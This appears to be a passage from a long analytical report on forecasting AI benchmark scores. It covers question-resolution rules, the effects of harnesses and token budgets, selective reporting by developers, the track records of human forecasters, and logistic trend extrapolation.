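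Even this careful rule didn't quite fit the result that settled the question. The question covered all seven RE-Bench tasks, but the result, an average score of 1.13, came from testing Gemini 3 Pro on only five. The average over seven could have been as low as 0.81, if the model had made no progress on the other two, or as high as 1.53, if those two had the highest maximum scores and the model had reached both. That range overlaps four answer brackets on Manifold. The true average was probably much closer to the middle, but the organisers could have avoided the problem by deciding in advance how to treat a partial run.

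### FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-3

| | RE-Bench | FrontierMath | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items | 7 research-engineering tasks | hundreds of mathematics problems | 135 games |
| What earns credit | improving on the starting code | a correct final answer | finishing levels in few actions |
| Early best AI score | 0.61 (end of 2024) | 2% (late 2024) | 0.50% (March 2026) |
| Human comparison | 0.66 for the median expert in 8 hours | experts' opinions of the difficulty | at least 2 of 10 people finished each game |

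FrontierMath's designers wrote original problems whose answers a program can check, and aimed to keep the chance of a correct guess below 1%. Automatic checking makes marking easy and consistent, although a system can still get credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. Binksmith and colleagues note that OpenAI commissioned the benchmark and has the problems and solutions, apart from a holdout set of 50 questions. A forecaster might reasonably want the holdout score reported separately, although OpenAI's access doesn't show that it trained on the problems. With 50 questions, a holdout score near 50% would have a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

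In ARC-AGI-3, a player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has to discover both the rules and the goal by acting. For each level that a system completes, ARC Prize divides the human baseline number of actions by the system's number and squares the ratio. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25%. Testers stop a system at five times the baseline, where it would get 4%. Later levels carry more weight than early ones. A system that scores 25% overall may therefore have won every game with twice as many actions as the human baseline, rather than a quarter of the games.

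### Calculators on MATH

A resolution rule has to cover tools that hardly anyone is using when the question opens. A version of GPT-4 that could run programs scored 84.3% on MATH, which led to a dispute over whether the result counted, because the ban on calculators was hard to find. A reader of Steinhardt's 2023 review pointed out that the text of the Metaculus question didn't rule the result out. The reply was that the restriction came from an early 2022 comment under a related question, and that the newer question might not have included it.

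The calculator ban was reasonable, because the competitions behind the problems ban calculators and the people whose scores served as the human baseline didn't have them either. According to the same reply, a calculator would be fine on MMLU, since many of the underlying exams allow one. But someone who had read only the question text couldn't have known any of this. The result came after the June 2023 deadline, so it mattered only for later deadlines. If it had counted towards those, it would have raised the record from 69.6% to 84.3% without a better model.

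### One model, two harnesses

The argument over ARC-AGI-3 was about memory. *ARC-AGI-3* set out ARC Prize's original policy that the official leaderboard would use no special harness, because a general AI shouldn't need help designed for the test. Early trials supported this. One harness was built by people who had worked from three public games. With it, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a version of one other game, but stayed at 0.0% on another. The gain came from a strategy people had built into the harness, and that strategy didn't carry over to every new game.

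In July 2026 OpenAI objected that the official setup wasn't neutral either. The setup discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters, so GPT-5.6 Sol had to work out the game again at each turn. With settings that keep the reasoning and summarise older material, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the 38.3% with 7.8%, but 7.8% is the model's score on the harder private games, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of the settings.

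François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, responded that testers still could not use harnesses made for the benchmark, but could use general settings available to every customer if they clearly reported the settings and the cost.

In September, ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's scores in both kinds of harness on the same day. The model's best score was 99.9% in the harness that preserved its hidden reasoning state and 62.7% in the other, but these came from different levels of reasoning effort. At matching levels, the gap between harnesses ranged from 35.9 points at maximum effort to 80.5 at low effort. With reasoning effort switched off, the model still scored 96.7% in the harness that preserved its reasoning state. The 99.9% run cost $18,817, and the 62.7% run cost $26,098.

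ARC Prize uses the standard harness to compare models under the same minimal conditions, and the other harness to measure how well a model does with the memory features its provider designed. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now includes results from both. The 62.7% score seems fairer for resolving a forecast made in March about the best official score, because it comes from conditions close to those ARC Prize had announced at the time. A new question could reasonably use either harness, as long as the writer names it.

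### How long the model may work

Even in a fixed harness, a score depends on how much computing the testers allow. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) gave six models much larger token budgets than usual on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers in each attempt at a task. Tokens are the pieces of text that a model reads or writes.

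| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, both software tests, were small partly because the budgets were already large and increased less than twofold. On HealthBench, a medical test, a budget more than 600 times as large made almost no difference, so a small budget increase can't explain that result. The FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems and has a spread of ±11.0 points, so it is a rough guide at best.

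Those gains also depend on generous scoring. An attempt at a yes/no task counted as solved if any of its answers was correct, even when the model couldn't tell which one. When McFadyen and colleagues counted only the first or the last answer, solve rates fell on most benchmarks. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, repeated answers added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each one was right and 9.3 when it didn't. A question about the "best score" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies how many submissions and what feedback are allowed.

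The budget matters especially for forecasts that run over several years. On FrontierMath the two oldest models, Opus 4 and GPT-5, levelled off early, while later models generally kept improving as the budget grew. A small fixed budget would hide some of the progress, but if the budget rises every year, nobody can tell how much of the gain comes from better models and how much from larger budgets. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets and comparing model generations at equal budgets. A forecast needs a single number, so the organisers could ask one question about a small budget and another about a large one.

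Forecasts about which model will lead also need to specify a token budget. In *Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026), the models' scores rise at different rates as the budget grows, and their rankings reverse. *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* (2026) treats a success rate as a property of a model under a stated protocol, harness and budget, not of the model alone.

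### Results that developers choose to publish

A record can include only published results. Epoch AI points out that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have beaten Gemini 3 Pro on RE-Bench if anyone had tested them. Many forecasters expected developers to avoid reporting high scores on Cybench, since evidence of hacking ability would attract scrutiny. EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI reported no result for Astra on GDPval, a test of professional work, so a question that relied on OpenAI's figures would have missed the company's new flagship model.

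The record can be too low if results are missing, or too high if developers report selectively. If a score varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 2 points, a developer who runs the test five times and publishes the best result gains about 2.3 points on average from luck.

Published figures can also change. TNW reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for Astra and found that five metrics had changed. The FrontierMath score for a competitor, Anthropic's Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. A question about whether that model had reached 80% would have resolved yes, then no, then yes, depending on when someone checked. OpenAI told Fortune that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points. If a rule relies on a developer's announcement, it should specify when the organisers will save a copy.

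A developer can also drop the measure that a forecast depends on. Respondents to the 2025 survey gave a median probability of 40% that OpenAI would report a "high" risk level for persuasion, on its own scale, by the end of the year. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its risk framework, so nobody can score those forecasts. It also changed how it tracked chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Binksmith and colleagues announced in May that the question on those risks would resolve as ambiguous, but Epoch AI's later table of results lists it as "Yes". The median forecast of 30% gets no score under the first ruling and a Brier penalty of 0.49 under the second.

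### Requiring several tests at once

Some question writers require a system to pass several tests, so that a specialist in one of them can't settle the question. A long-running example is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020). Its criteria appear in full under an older title, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*. A single system must be able to:

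- reliably pass a Turing test, in which it has to convince judges in conversation that it is human, at the standard of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college admissions exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
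- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be "unified", for example by being able to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem. This rules out a bundle of separate programs, one for each test. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

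A target like this is met only when the last test is passed. Its probability can't be higher than that of the least likely test, and it may be much lower. Suppose a forecaster gives each of the four tests an 80% chance of being passed by some date. If the tests are always passed or failed together, the chance of passing all four is also 80%. If they are independent, it is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. If no two of them would ever fail together, it is only 20%. A forecaster therefore needs to estimate how the abilities are related as well as how likely each one is.

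The last unmet requirement may be one that nobody is trying to meet. A developer has little commercial reason to show that a model trained on a vast amount of text saw fewer than ten SAT exams. If the question stays open for that reason, the delay is weak evidence of how general AI systems have become.

The latest available median, from Metaculus' list of AGI questions on 26 July 2026, is 23 August 2028. It was 19 April 2027 in August 2025 and 11 April 2028 in April 2026. The passage of time could explain this shift, even if forecasters did not become more pessimistic. In August 2025, the crowd put a 25% chance on dates before 9 January 2026. Once that day passed without a resolution, a forecaster who changed nothing else had to rescale the remaining 75% to total 100%. Her new median would be the old distribution's 62.5th percentile, which lay somewhere between April 2027 and June 2030.

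### A model resolution rule

Suppose the question is "What will be the highest score by any AI system on RepairBench 1.0 by 31 December 2027?" RepairBench is an invented test of 200 private software-repair tasks, and an equally invented Benchmark Institute runs it. On the opening day the record is 14%, and professional programmers with four hours per task average 71%. The rule could read:

1. The score is the percentage of the 200 tasks in version 1.0 on which the system's repair passes every hidden test. The Institute runs each system three times and reports the average to one decimal place.
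2. Only the Institute's own runs count. It tests every model that the eight developers listed below release to paying customers by the deadline, whether or not they ask for a test, and finishes by 31 January 2028.
3. Each system works in the Institute's standard harness 1.0. It may run programs but has no internet access. It may use up to 10 million tokens and $40 per task, and submits one repair without first learning whether it is correct.
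4. The Institute may publish scores from developers' own harnesses separately, but they do not settle this question.
5. If the Institute finds by 31 January 2028 that a system trained on the private tasks, that system's score does not count.
6. If the Institute finds faulty tasks by the same date, it removes them and recalculates every score. If it removes more than 20, the question is void.
7. If the Institute cannot run all 200 tasks, the reserve tester named below does so under the same conditions. If neither can finish by 31 March 2028, the question is void.
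8. Three named judges, none of whom has made a forecast on this question, settle disputes by majority vote.

The spending limit works out to at most $24,000 per model, slightly less than the cost of ARC Prize's best standard-harness run of GPT-6 Astra.

Suppose that in December 2027 a developer announces a score of 91% in its own harness. The Institute tests the same model and counts 386 successes in 600 attempts, or 64.3%, which is the highest score of any system. It then discovers four faulty tasks, all of which the model failed in every run. Removing them leaves 386 successes in 588 attempts, and the question resolves at 65.6%. Forecasters could have seen from rule 4, before answering, that scores like the 91% wouldn't count.

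## How human forecasters have done on AI benchmarks

Forecasters underestimated progress on AI benchmarks in several forecasting exercises, but in others they were close or overestimated it. The results depended a lot on who was forecasting, which benchmarks the organisers chose, and whether scores had just jumped. People who follow AI often say that forecasters underestimate progress, a view that the MATH result of 2022 made popular.

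### Benchmarks and other signs of progress

In 2019 the foundation Open Philanthropy commissioned a set of questions about AI from Metaculus, whose forecasters competed for prize money. They made predictions six months to more than six years ahead about benchmark scores, computing power, the number of new machine-learning papers, and economic indicators such as the market value of technology companies. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had clear answers. Forecasters had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of papers. They had also slightly overestimated the economic indicators, but that error was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

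Prieto, who did the analysis, sees problems with concluding from it that AI advances quickly on tests and slowly everywhere else. Some of the other questions measured AI progress poorly. Several used the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which mostly run numerical simulations, and some of the top machines don't have the graphics processors that developers use to train AI. The number of papers in a six-month window may depend more on conference dates than on growth in the field. Most of the forecasts also came due before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so they provide little evidence about later years.

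The Metaculus crowd wasn't especially accurate on these questions. Its average log score was 0.701, compared with 2.17 for all resolved numerical questions on the site. Higher scores are better, and a forecast spread evenly over the allowed range scores zero. About 30% of the forecasts did no better than that. Scores didn't improve with more forecasters or a shorter wait for the answer. When the crowd was too optimistic, it was usually far too optimistic. Results fell below its 10th percentile more often than between its 10th and 50th, whereas with well-calibrated forecasts they would fall between the 10th and 50th four times as often as below the 10th.

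Prieto also looked at a smaller series from late 2019 and early 2020, in which top Metaculus forecasters and AI safety experts took part. They averaged 1.766 on 11 numerical questions and showed no bias in either direction. They may have been better forecasters, or the questions, which were different, may have been easier.

### Steinhardt's contest and its second year

Steinhardt's 2021 contest drew on professional forecasters at Hypermind, with a prize pool of $5,000 per benchmark spread over four yearly deadlines. MATH and MMLU got most of the attention, but the contest also covered Adversarial CIFAR-10 and Something Something v2. The first tests whether a system can recognise small pictures subtly altered to fool it, and the second tests whether it can identify what people are doing with objects in short videos. For June 2022 the forecasters expected 70.4% on the altered pictures and 73.0%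 on the videos. Progress was somewhat slower than forecast on the pictures and somewhat faster on the videos. Both results were closer to the forecasts than those on MATH and MMLU.

The forecasters underestimated progress on three benchmarks and overestimated it on the fourth, the only one that tested robustness. The large language models that greatly raised scores on MATH and MMLU probably did much less to make systems resistant to doctored images.

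To check whether he had simply hired poor forecasters, Steinhardt paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of the highest MATH score in 2026 from Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a strong track record. The group used software that didn't limit the shape of its distribution. It gave about a 25% chance that the 2026 score would be above 50.3%, which Minerva reached in 2022. Steinhardt himself had been surprised when the Hypermind forecasters predicted more than 50% for 2025. When his group released MATH, at least one person told them the dataset was pointless because the problems were so far beyond what machines could do. He suspects that the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters, but nobody had recorded researchers' predictions.

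In July 2022, after Minerva's release, Jacob Steinhardt published his own forecasts for June 2023. The MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast, slightly below his median, and the MMLU result fell at the 66th, slightly above it. The Metaculus crowd's forecasts on the same day were similar but a little more optimistic.

The Hypermind forecasters had a month longer and did well on MATH. Their distribution was narrower than Steinhardt's but still contained the result. On MMLU, however, the result was far outside their distribution for the second year running. Their median in July had been 72.5%, and Steinhardt had pointed out that combining two existing methods would give about 74.2%. One participant later blamed the website's design. He remembered it showing the current score next to the question, which he said drew less informed forecasters towards that score.

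The same participant had stayed out of the MMLU question in another tournament because he knew GPT-4's result months before the public did. Other readers disagreed about whether he should have abstained. One argued that prediction markets benefit from inside information, and another that he owed confidentiality to the people who had trusted him with it. If insiders usually abstain, a crowd will lack its best-informed members whenever a developer has a much stronger unreleased model.

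Because Steinhardt had written down his reasons, he could also check whether his forecast had been right for those reasons. He could easily imagine the improvements he listed adding 14 points on MATH, and the actual gain was about 18. The record score came from a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further on mathematics. By his reasoning, a larger and better-trained model should have added about 6 points.

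He hadn't considered that the next record-holding model might be trained on less mathematical text than the last one. OpenAI's researchers used 1.5 billion tokens, compared with 26 billion for Minerva. He thinks much of the remaining gain came from training the model on its own correct solutions, written out step by step. A similar technique had raised scores on another mathematics test from 74% to 82%. He had expected step-by-step reasoning to improve, but mainly through changes in how people used a finished model.

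On MMLU, he had correctly expected most of the gain to come from scale. He had also predicted gains from better prompting. Suitable prompting methods existed, but nobody had formally reported an MMLU score using them, so they didn't affect the record. He called his reasoning on MATH "good but not great", which seems fair. Two results near the middle of his forecast distributions could easily be luck, but his written reasons made perhaps half a dozen claims, and most held up.

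### Experts and superforecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on particular risks. Superforecasters are people with an exceptional record of accuracy, most of whom placed in the top 2% of a forecasting tournament funded by a US intelligence research agency. Its organiser, the Forecasting Research Institute, rewarded both accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments in the XPT. By mid-2025, 38 of the XPT's 172 questions had answers.

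Four of those concerned AI benchmarks or competitions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probability that each group had put on what happened:

| | AI experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
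| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated progress, but the experts underestimated it by less. If we treat each figure as a single forecast, the experts' log score is better by about 1.0 per question, which means they typically gave the actual outcome 2.8 times as much probability as the other group did. The four questions are closely related, though, so they provide much weaker evidence than four independent questions would.

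Steinhardt suggests that the experts may have done better than the superforecasters simply because they heard about Minerva in time. In the opening stage of the tournament, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the MATH record in 2024 was only 55%, even though Minerva had already reached 50.3% or was about to. They later raised their forecasts, and one of them cited the first-year results of Steinhardt's contest as a warning not to underestimate progress again.

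The experts' record in other fields also makes their lead on AI less impressive. Climate experts expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 per kilogram in 2024, and superforecasters expected $4.50. It cost $7.50. The experts' median forecast for the amount of carbon dioxide that machines would remove from the air was 0.60 million tonnes a year, and the superforecasters' was 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Experts expected more progress than superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all the questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

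Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat two very simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the algorithms did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. Benchmark scores don't change slowly, so the no-change algorithm's advantage must have come from other questions. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There was weak evidence that this median beat the no-change forecast, but no evidence that it beat the trend forecast.

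A newer project by the same institute, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), has surveyed experts, superforecasters and the public roughly monthly since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of leading AI companies. The median expert expected AI systems to score 75% on the first three tiers of FrontierMath by 2030, while the median member of the public expected 50%. Experts and superforecasters mostly agreed, and where they didn't, the experts usually expected more progress.

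Superforecasters sometimes expect faster AI progress than experts do. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), the median superforecaster expected AI-discovered drugs to account for 45% of the sales of recently approved US drugs in 2040, while the median expert expected 25%. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters also gave the earliest median date of any group, 2028, for AI systems to beat top human forecasters on a benchmark. The large gap between experts and superforecasters in 2022 may therefore not be permanent, since superforecasters have had several years of surprising AI results to learn from.

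### The survey for 2025

AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, ran its survey from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. The 421 respondents were volunteers who mostly came through its newsletter and social media, and the only reward was a place on a public leaderboard. They were a very unusual group. According to Epoch AI, half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people, and three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Of the 73% with some experience in AI, most had five years or less.

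The table compares their median forecasts with the results, with skill measured against a forecast of no change.

| | Starting record | Median forecast | Result | Skill | Share of 80% intervals containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 | 86.6% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% | 0.73 | 87.0% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 0.57 | 70.0% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 | 85.8% |
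| FrontierMath | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 | 76.5% |

These are good forecasts. The respondents expected very large gains in a single year, and those gains mostly happened. Their forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, where many respondents reasoned from the difficulty of the tasks instead of extending the trend.

Across all five benchmarks, about 81% of the 80% intervals contained the result. (The OSWorld figure may depend on an earlier result of 66.3%, which Epoch AI later corrected.) This is weak evidence of good calibration, because there were only five results and every interval for a benchmark was checked against the same one. Giving an interval was also optional, and on RE-Bench only 149 of 380 respondents gave a valid one. They may have been the more careful forecasters.

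The near-perfect FrontierMath forecast was partly luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its model o3, with a FrontierMath score of about 24%. Epoch AI reports that the median forecast was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high afterwards, which implies medians of roughly 10% and 50%. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 ranked forecasters who answered before o3 and 275 who answered after it. Combining the two groups gave a median of 40%. If the survey had closed in mid-December, before the announcement, its FrontierMath forecast would have been another case of forecasters underestimating AI.

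Other forecasters also expected too much after o3. On Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024), an early crowd of 15 had a median forecast of 65.7%, and even its lower quartile, 52%, was well above the result. A later Metaculus estimate from 22 forecasters was 42.4%. Epoch AI's review describes a similar mistake by its writer, who had thought 75% a reasonable forecast because about a quarter of the problems were at undergraduate level and half at graduate level. But those levels didn't separate the problems AI could solve from the ones it couldn't. Anyone who extrapolated from 24% also started too high, because that score came from OpenAI's own testing, and o3's highest score in Epoch AI's tests was closer to 18.7%.

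The respondents did worse on questions about AI's effects. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have combined annualised revenue of $16 billion by the end of 2025, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure of $4.7 billion, which relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents reasoned that revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew about 4.8-fold from Epoch AI's figure. Tripling that figure would have given only $19.2 billion.

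Respondents overestimated how many Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, but the figure was only about 0.6%. They gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for its own models from low to medium for cybersecurity, and a 65% chance that it would do so for autonomy. OpenAI made both changes. Epoch AI thinks the 30% chance they gave to a high rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks was too low mainly because they underestimated how much a model could help people with only basic training.

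In the Metaculus tournament, forecasters had underestimated benchmark results and, if anything, overestimated economic indicators. In 2025, a group that was unusually optimistic about AI got the benchmarks about right but underestimated revenue by almost half. So forecasts can't be relied on to be too low for benchmarks and too high for economic measures.

### Forecasts for 2026

Between 20 November and 20 December 2025, LEAP asked for forecasts of the best score on the hard section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

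The forecast missed, but the miss is less dramatic than it sounds. The site changes its problems over time, and GPT-5.2's score comes from the set for the third quarter of 2025. A model might do worse on a later set, although the institute says the question will resolve at 33% or higher. A reader also pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five of them, while a score of 14% would mean solving about two. The top four earlier models had each solved one, for a total of three different problems, so GPT-5.2 solved only two that no earlier model had.

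Luck affects the record because there are only 15 problems and the record is the best score among many systems. A system with a true success rate of 14% would solve five or more of the problems about 5% of the time. Even so, experts had expected the record to take five years to reach 33%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that LEAP's forecasts of task length for the end of 2026 were also nearly met within weeks.

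AI Digest ran its survey again for 2026, with questions on benchmarks, revenue, public opinion and how much AI speeds up work. Responses closed on 25 January, and the questions resolve at the end of the year. A matching prediction market, Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, gives some idea of expectations for the hardest FrontierMath problems. In both February and May 2026, traders gave a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more, and in May their median was between 60% and 70%. In September, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of Tier 4. The market's rule allows updated versions of comparable difficulty, so the traders' forecast will very probably prove far too low.

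Tier 4 is much harder than the first three tiers, so that score means AI systems have almost certainly already passed 75% on those tiers, the level LEAP forecast for 2030. Only 23% of the experts in Murphy and colleagues' paper had a median forecast of 90% or higher.

Progress in 2026 has been less surprising outside mathematics. In January, the blogger at Planned Obsolescence chose two tasks in each of five areas, giving one about an 80% chance of being done by AI within the year and the other about 20%. By mid-August, an AI system had finished a Pokémon game and several had solved the hardest problem of the 2026 mathematical olympiad. AI could probably make a simple visual novel, and had arguably met the harder mathematics target. No AI system had organised a wedding for 100 guests. The expected number of successes by the end of the year was five, and AI had achieved three or four with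 more than four months left. The blogger estimates that milestones are coming 30 to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and logistics roughly on track, but adds that they chose the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which also tends to make them easier for AI.

### Grading a scenario

*AI 2027* is harder to grade because it is a story, so graders have to decide which sentences are predictions and when they were meant to come true. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published it in 2025 to describe how automating AI research might lead to a surge in AI capabilities. When the group graded the scenario's predictions for 2025, readers raised these problems. The group told one reader that continual learning, in which a model goes on learning after its release, should not count as a prediction for 2025 because it appears in the story only in early 2027.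 Another reader asked for the release dates of two fictional models, because the website and a widely shared graph seemed to give different ones.

Some quantities in the story are also hard to measure, such as uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) lists a METR study that found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2 and a survey of Anthropic's staff that gave an average of 4. METR thinks its own figures are too low because people who expected AI to help them were less likely to take part. If a scenario had predicted an uplift of 2, a grader could call it much too high or much too low, depending on which estimate they used.

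The group's numerical forecasts are easier to judge. Three staff members who shared their names placed 10th, 16th and 41st out of 413 in the 2025 survey. Compared with other forecasters, they did best on Cybench and public concern. Two did worst on RE-Bench and the third on SWE-bench Verified, and in each case they had expected too much progress. By April 2026, the group was expecting too little progress instead. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) says that AI had improved at programming tasks faster than the group expected over the previous three to five months.

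### Do forecasters underestimate benchmarks?

| | Too low | About right | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypermind, 2021 (for 2022) | MATH, MMLU, Something Something v2 | | adversarial CIFAR-10 |
| Metaculus crowd (for June 2023) | | | MATH |
| XPT, 2022 | MATH, MMLU, QuALITY, mathematical olympiad | | |
| AI Digest survey (for 2025) | Cybench, OSWorld | RE-Bench, FrontierMath | SWE-bench Verified |
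| LEAP, late 2025 (for 2026) | LiveCodeBench Pro Hard | | |

Forecasts have been too low more often than too high, and nearly all the biggest misses have been too low. This is partly a matter of timing. Forecasts made before a new method arrived, such as Minerva in 2022 or o3 in December 2024, were much too low, while those made soon afterwards were far more accurate and sometimes too high. For example, the Metaculus crowd's median forecast for MATH in June 2023, 76.3%, was nearly 7 points too high. Roughly this pattern of errors results when scores rise in jumps and forecasters expect the most recent pace to continue.

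The choice of benchmark also affects forecasting errors. Organisers prefer new and difficult tests on which scores are still low, and developers work hard to raise scores on many of them. Low scores also leave more room to underestimate a result than to overestimate it. When the forecast for MATH was 12.7% and the record stood at 6.9%, the result could be at most 5.8 points below the forecast but up to 87.3 points above it. Even forecasters who were too high as often as too low would make their largest and most memorable errors when they were too low. On a test of robustness, in which fewer developers had a commercial interest, the forecast was too high.

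AI Digest's respondents, who followed AI closely and expected rapid progress, had good median forecasts, while the 2022 superforecasters, who were generalists, had poor ones. However, the people who expect the fastest progress are not necessarily the best forecasters. Within the AI Digest survey, people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher benchmark forecasts than the rest, but Epoch AI found no significant difference in their scores. If anything, those who expected it later did slightly better.

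Grading forecasts before their deadline also makes forecasters look more cautious than they are, because a forecast is shown to be too low as soon as a record passes it but can't be shown to be too high until the deadline. Suppose ten forecasts are due in December, and five will turn out too low and five too high. If records have passed three of them by September, a review then would find three misses, all too low. The LEAP and Manifold forecasts for 2026 have this problem. So does the XPT question about the mathematical olympiad, which asked for the year of AI's first gold medal and had an answer by 2025 only because the medal came early. The verdicts on MATH in 2022 and on the AI Digest survey don't have it, since those forecasts had fixed dates that had passed.

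If a forecaster had assumed that people always underestimate benchmark scores and added ten points to every AI Digest median, the average miss on the four benchmarks scored in percentages would have fallen from 10.1 points to 9.8. The forecasts for Cybench and OSWorld would have been more accurate, and those for FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified less accurate.

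## Forecasts from trend lines and scaling laws, and how they are backtested

Extending the current trend beat the individual forecasters in the 2022 tournament, so a curve fitted to past benchmark scores might also do better than people. Its accuracy depends mostly on how much of the rise in scores has already happened and how far ahead the forecast extends.

### From past scores to a forecast

A statistical forecast starts with a predictor, a quantity that is related to the score and can be known or estimated for future models. The usual choices are release date, training compute (the number of floating-point operations, or FLOP, used in training), and scores on other benchmarks. Release date is the easiest to use. Training compute is more directly connected to ability, but developers often keep it secret. In Costa's audit, compute estimates were missing for 19 of 27 closed systems, including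 every closed release from 2026, and only seven systems had both a compute estimate and a time horizon.

The next step is to fit a curve. Scores can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%, and they often climb slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so most forecasters use an S-shaped logistic curve:

$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(ax+b)}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{\text{score}}{1-\text{score}} = ax+b$$

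Here *x* is the predictor, *a* sets how steep the curve is, and *b* shifts it left or right. In the second form, the log-odds are a straight line in *x*, so fitting the curve to past results requires estimating only *a* and *b*. Putting a future value of *x* into the formula gives the forecast.

The forecaster also has to decide which models to include and where to set the curve's floor and ceiling. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to predict record scores, so their date-based fits included only models that no earlier model had beaten. They set the ceiling at 100% for every benchmark except RE-Bench. Faulty test items can make the real ceiling lower. Guessing raises the floor to about 25% on a test with four answer options, as Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*.

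Finally, the forecast needs an uncertainty interval. Pimpale and colleagues used bootstrapping. They drew 10,000 random samples from their data, refitted the curve to each, and measured how much the forecasts varied. This shows how much the forecast depends on which models are in the data, but it doesn't allow for a change in the trend itself, such as one caused by a new way of training models.

### Why scores near the floor are a poor guide

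Suppose a test has 100 items, and three models released a year apart get 1, 2 and 4 right. A straight line fitted to the log-odds of their scores gives a forecast of 41% four years after the last model. The table shows how the forecast changes if one of the models gets one more item right, and compares this with the effect for three models scoring around 50%.

| Items right (oldest to newest model) | Forecast four years after the newest | Years from the newest until 90% |
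|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4 | 41% | 7.6 |
| **2**, 2, 4 | 13% | 15.4 |
| 1, 2, **5** | 58% | 6.3 |
| 20, 33, 50 | 94% | 3.2 |
| **21**, 33, 50 | 93% | 3.3 |
| 20, 33, **51** | 95% | 3.0 |

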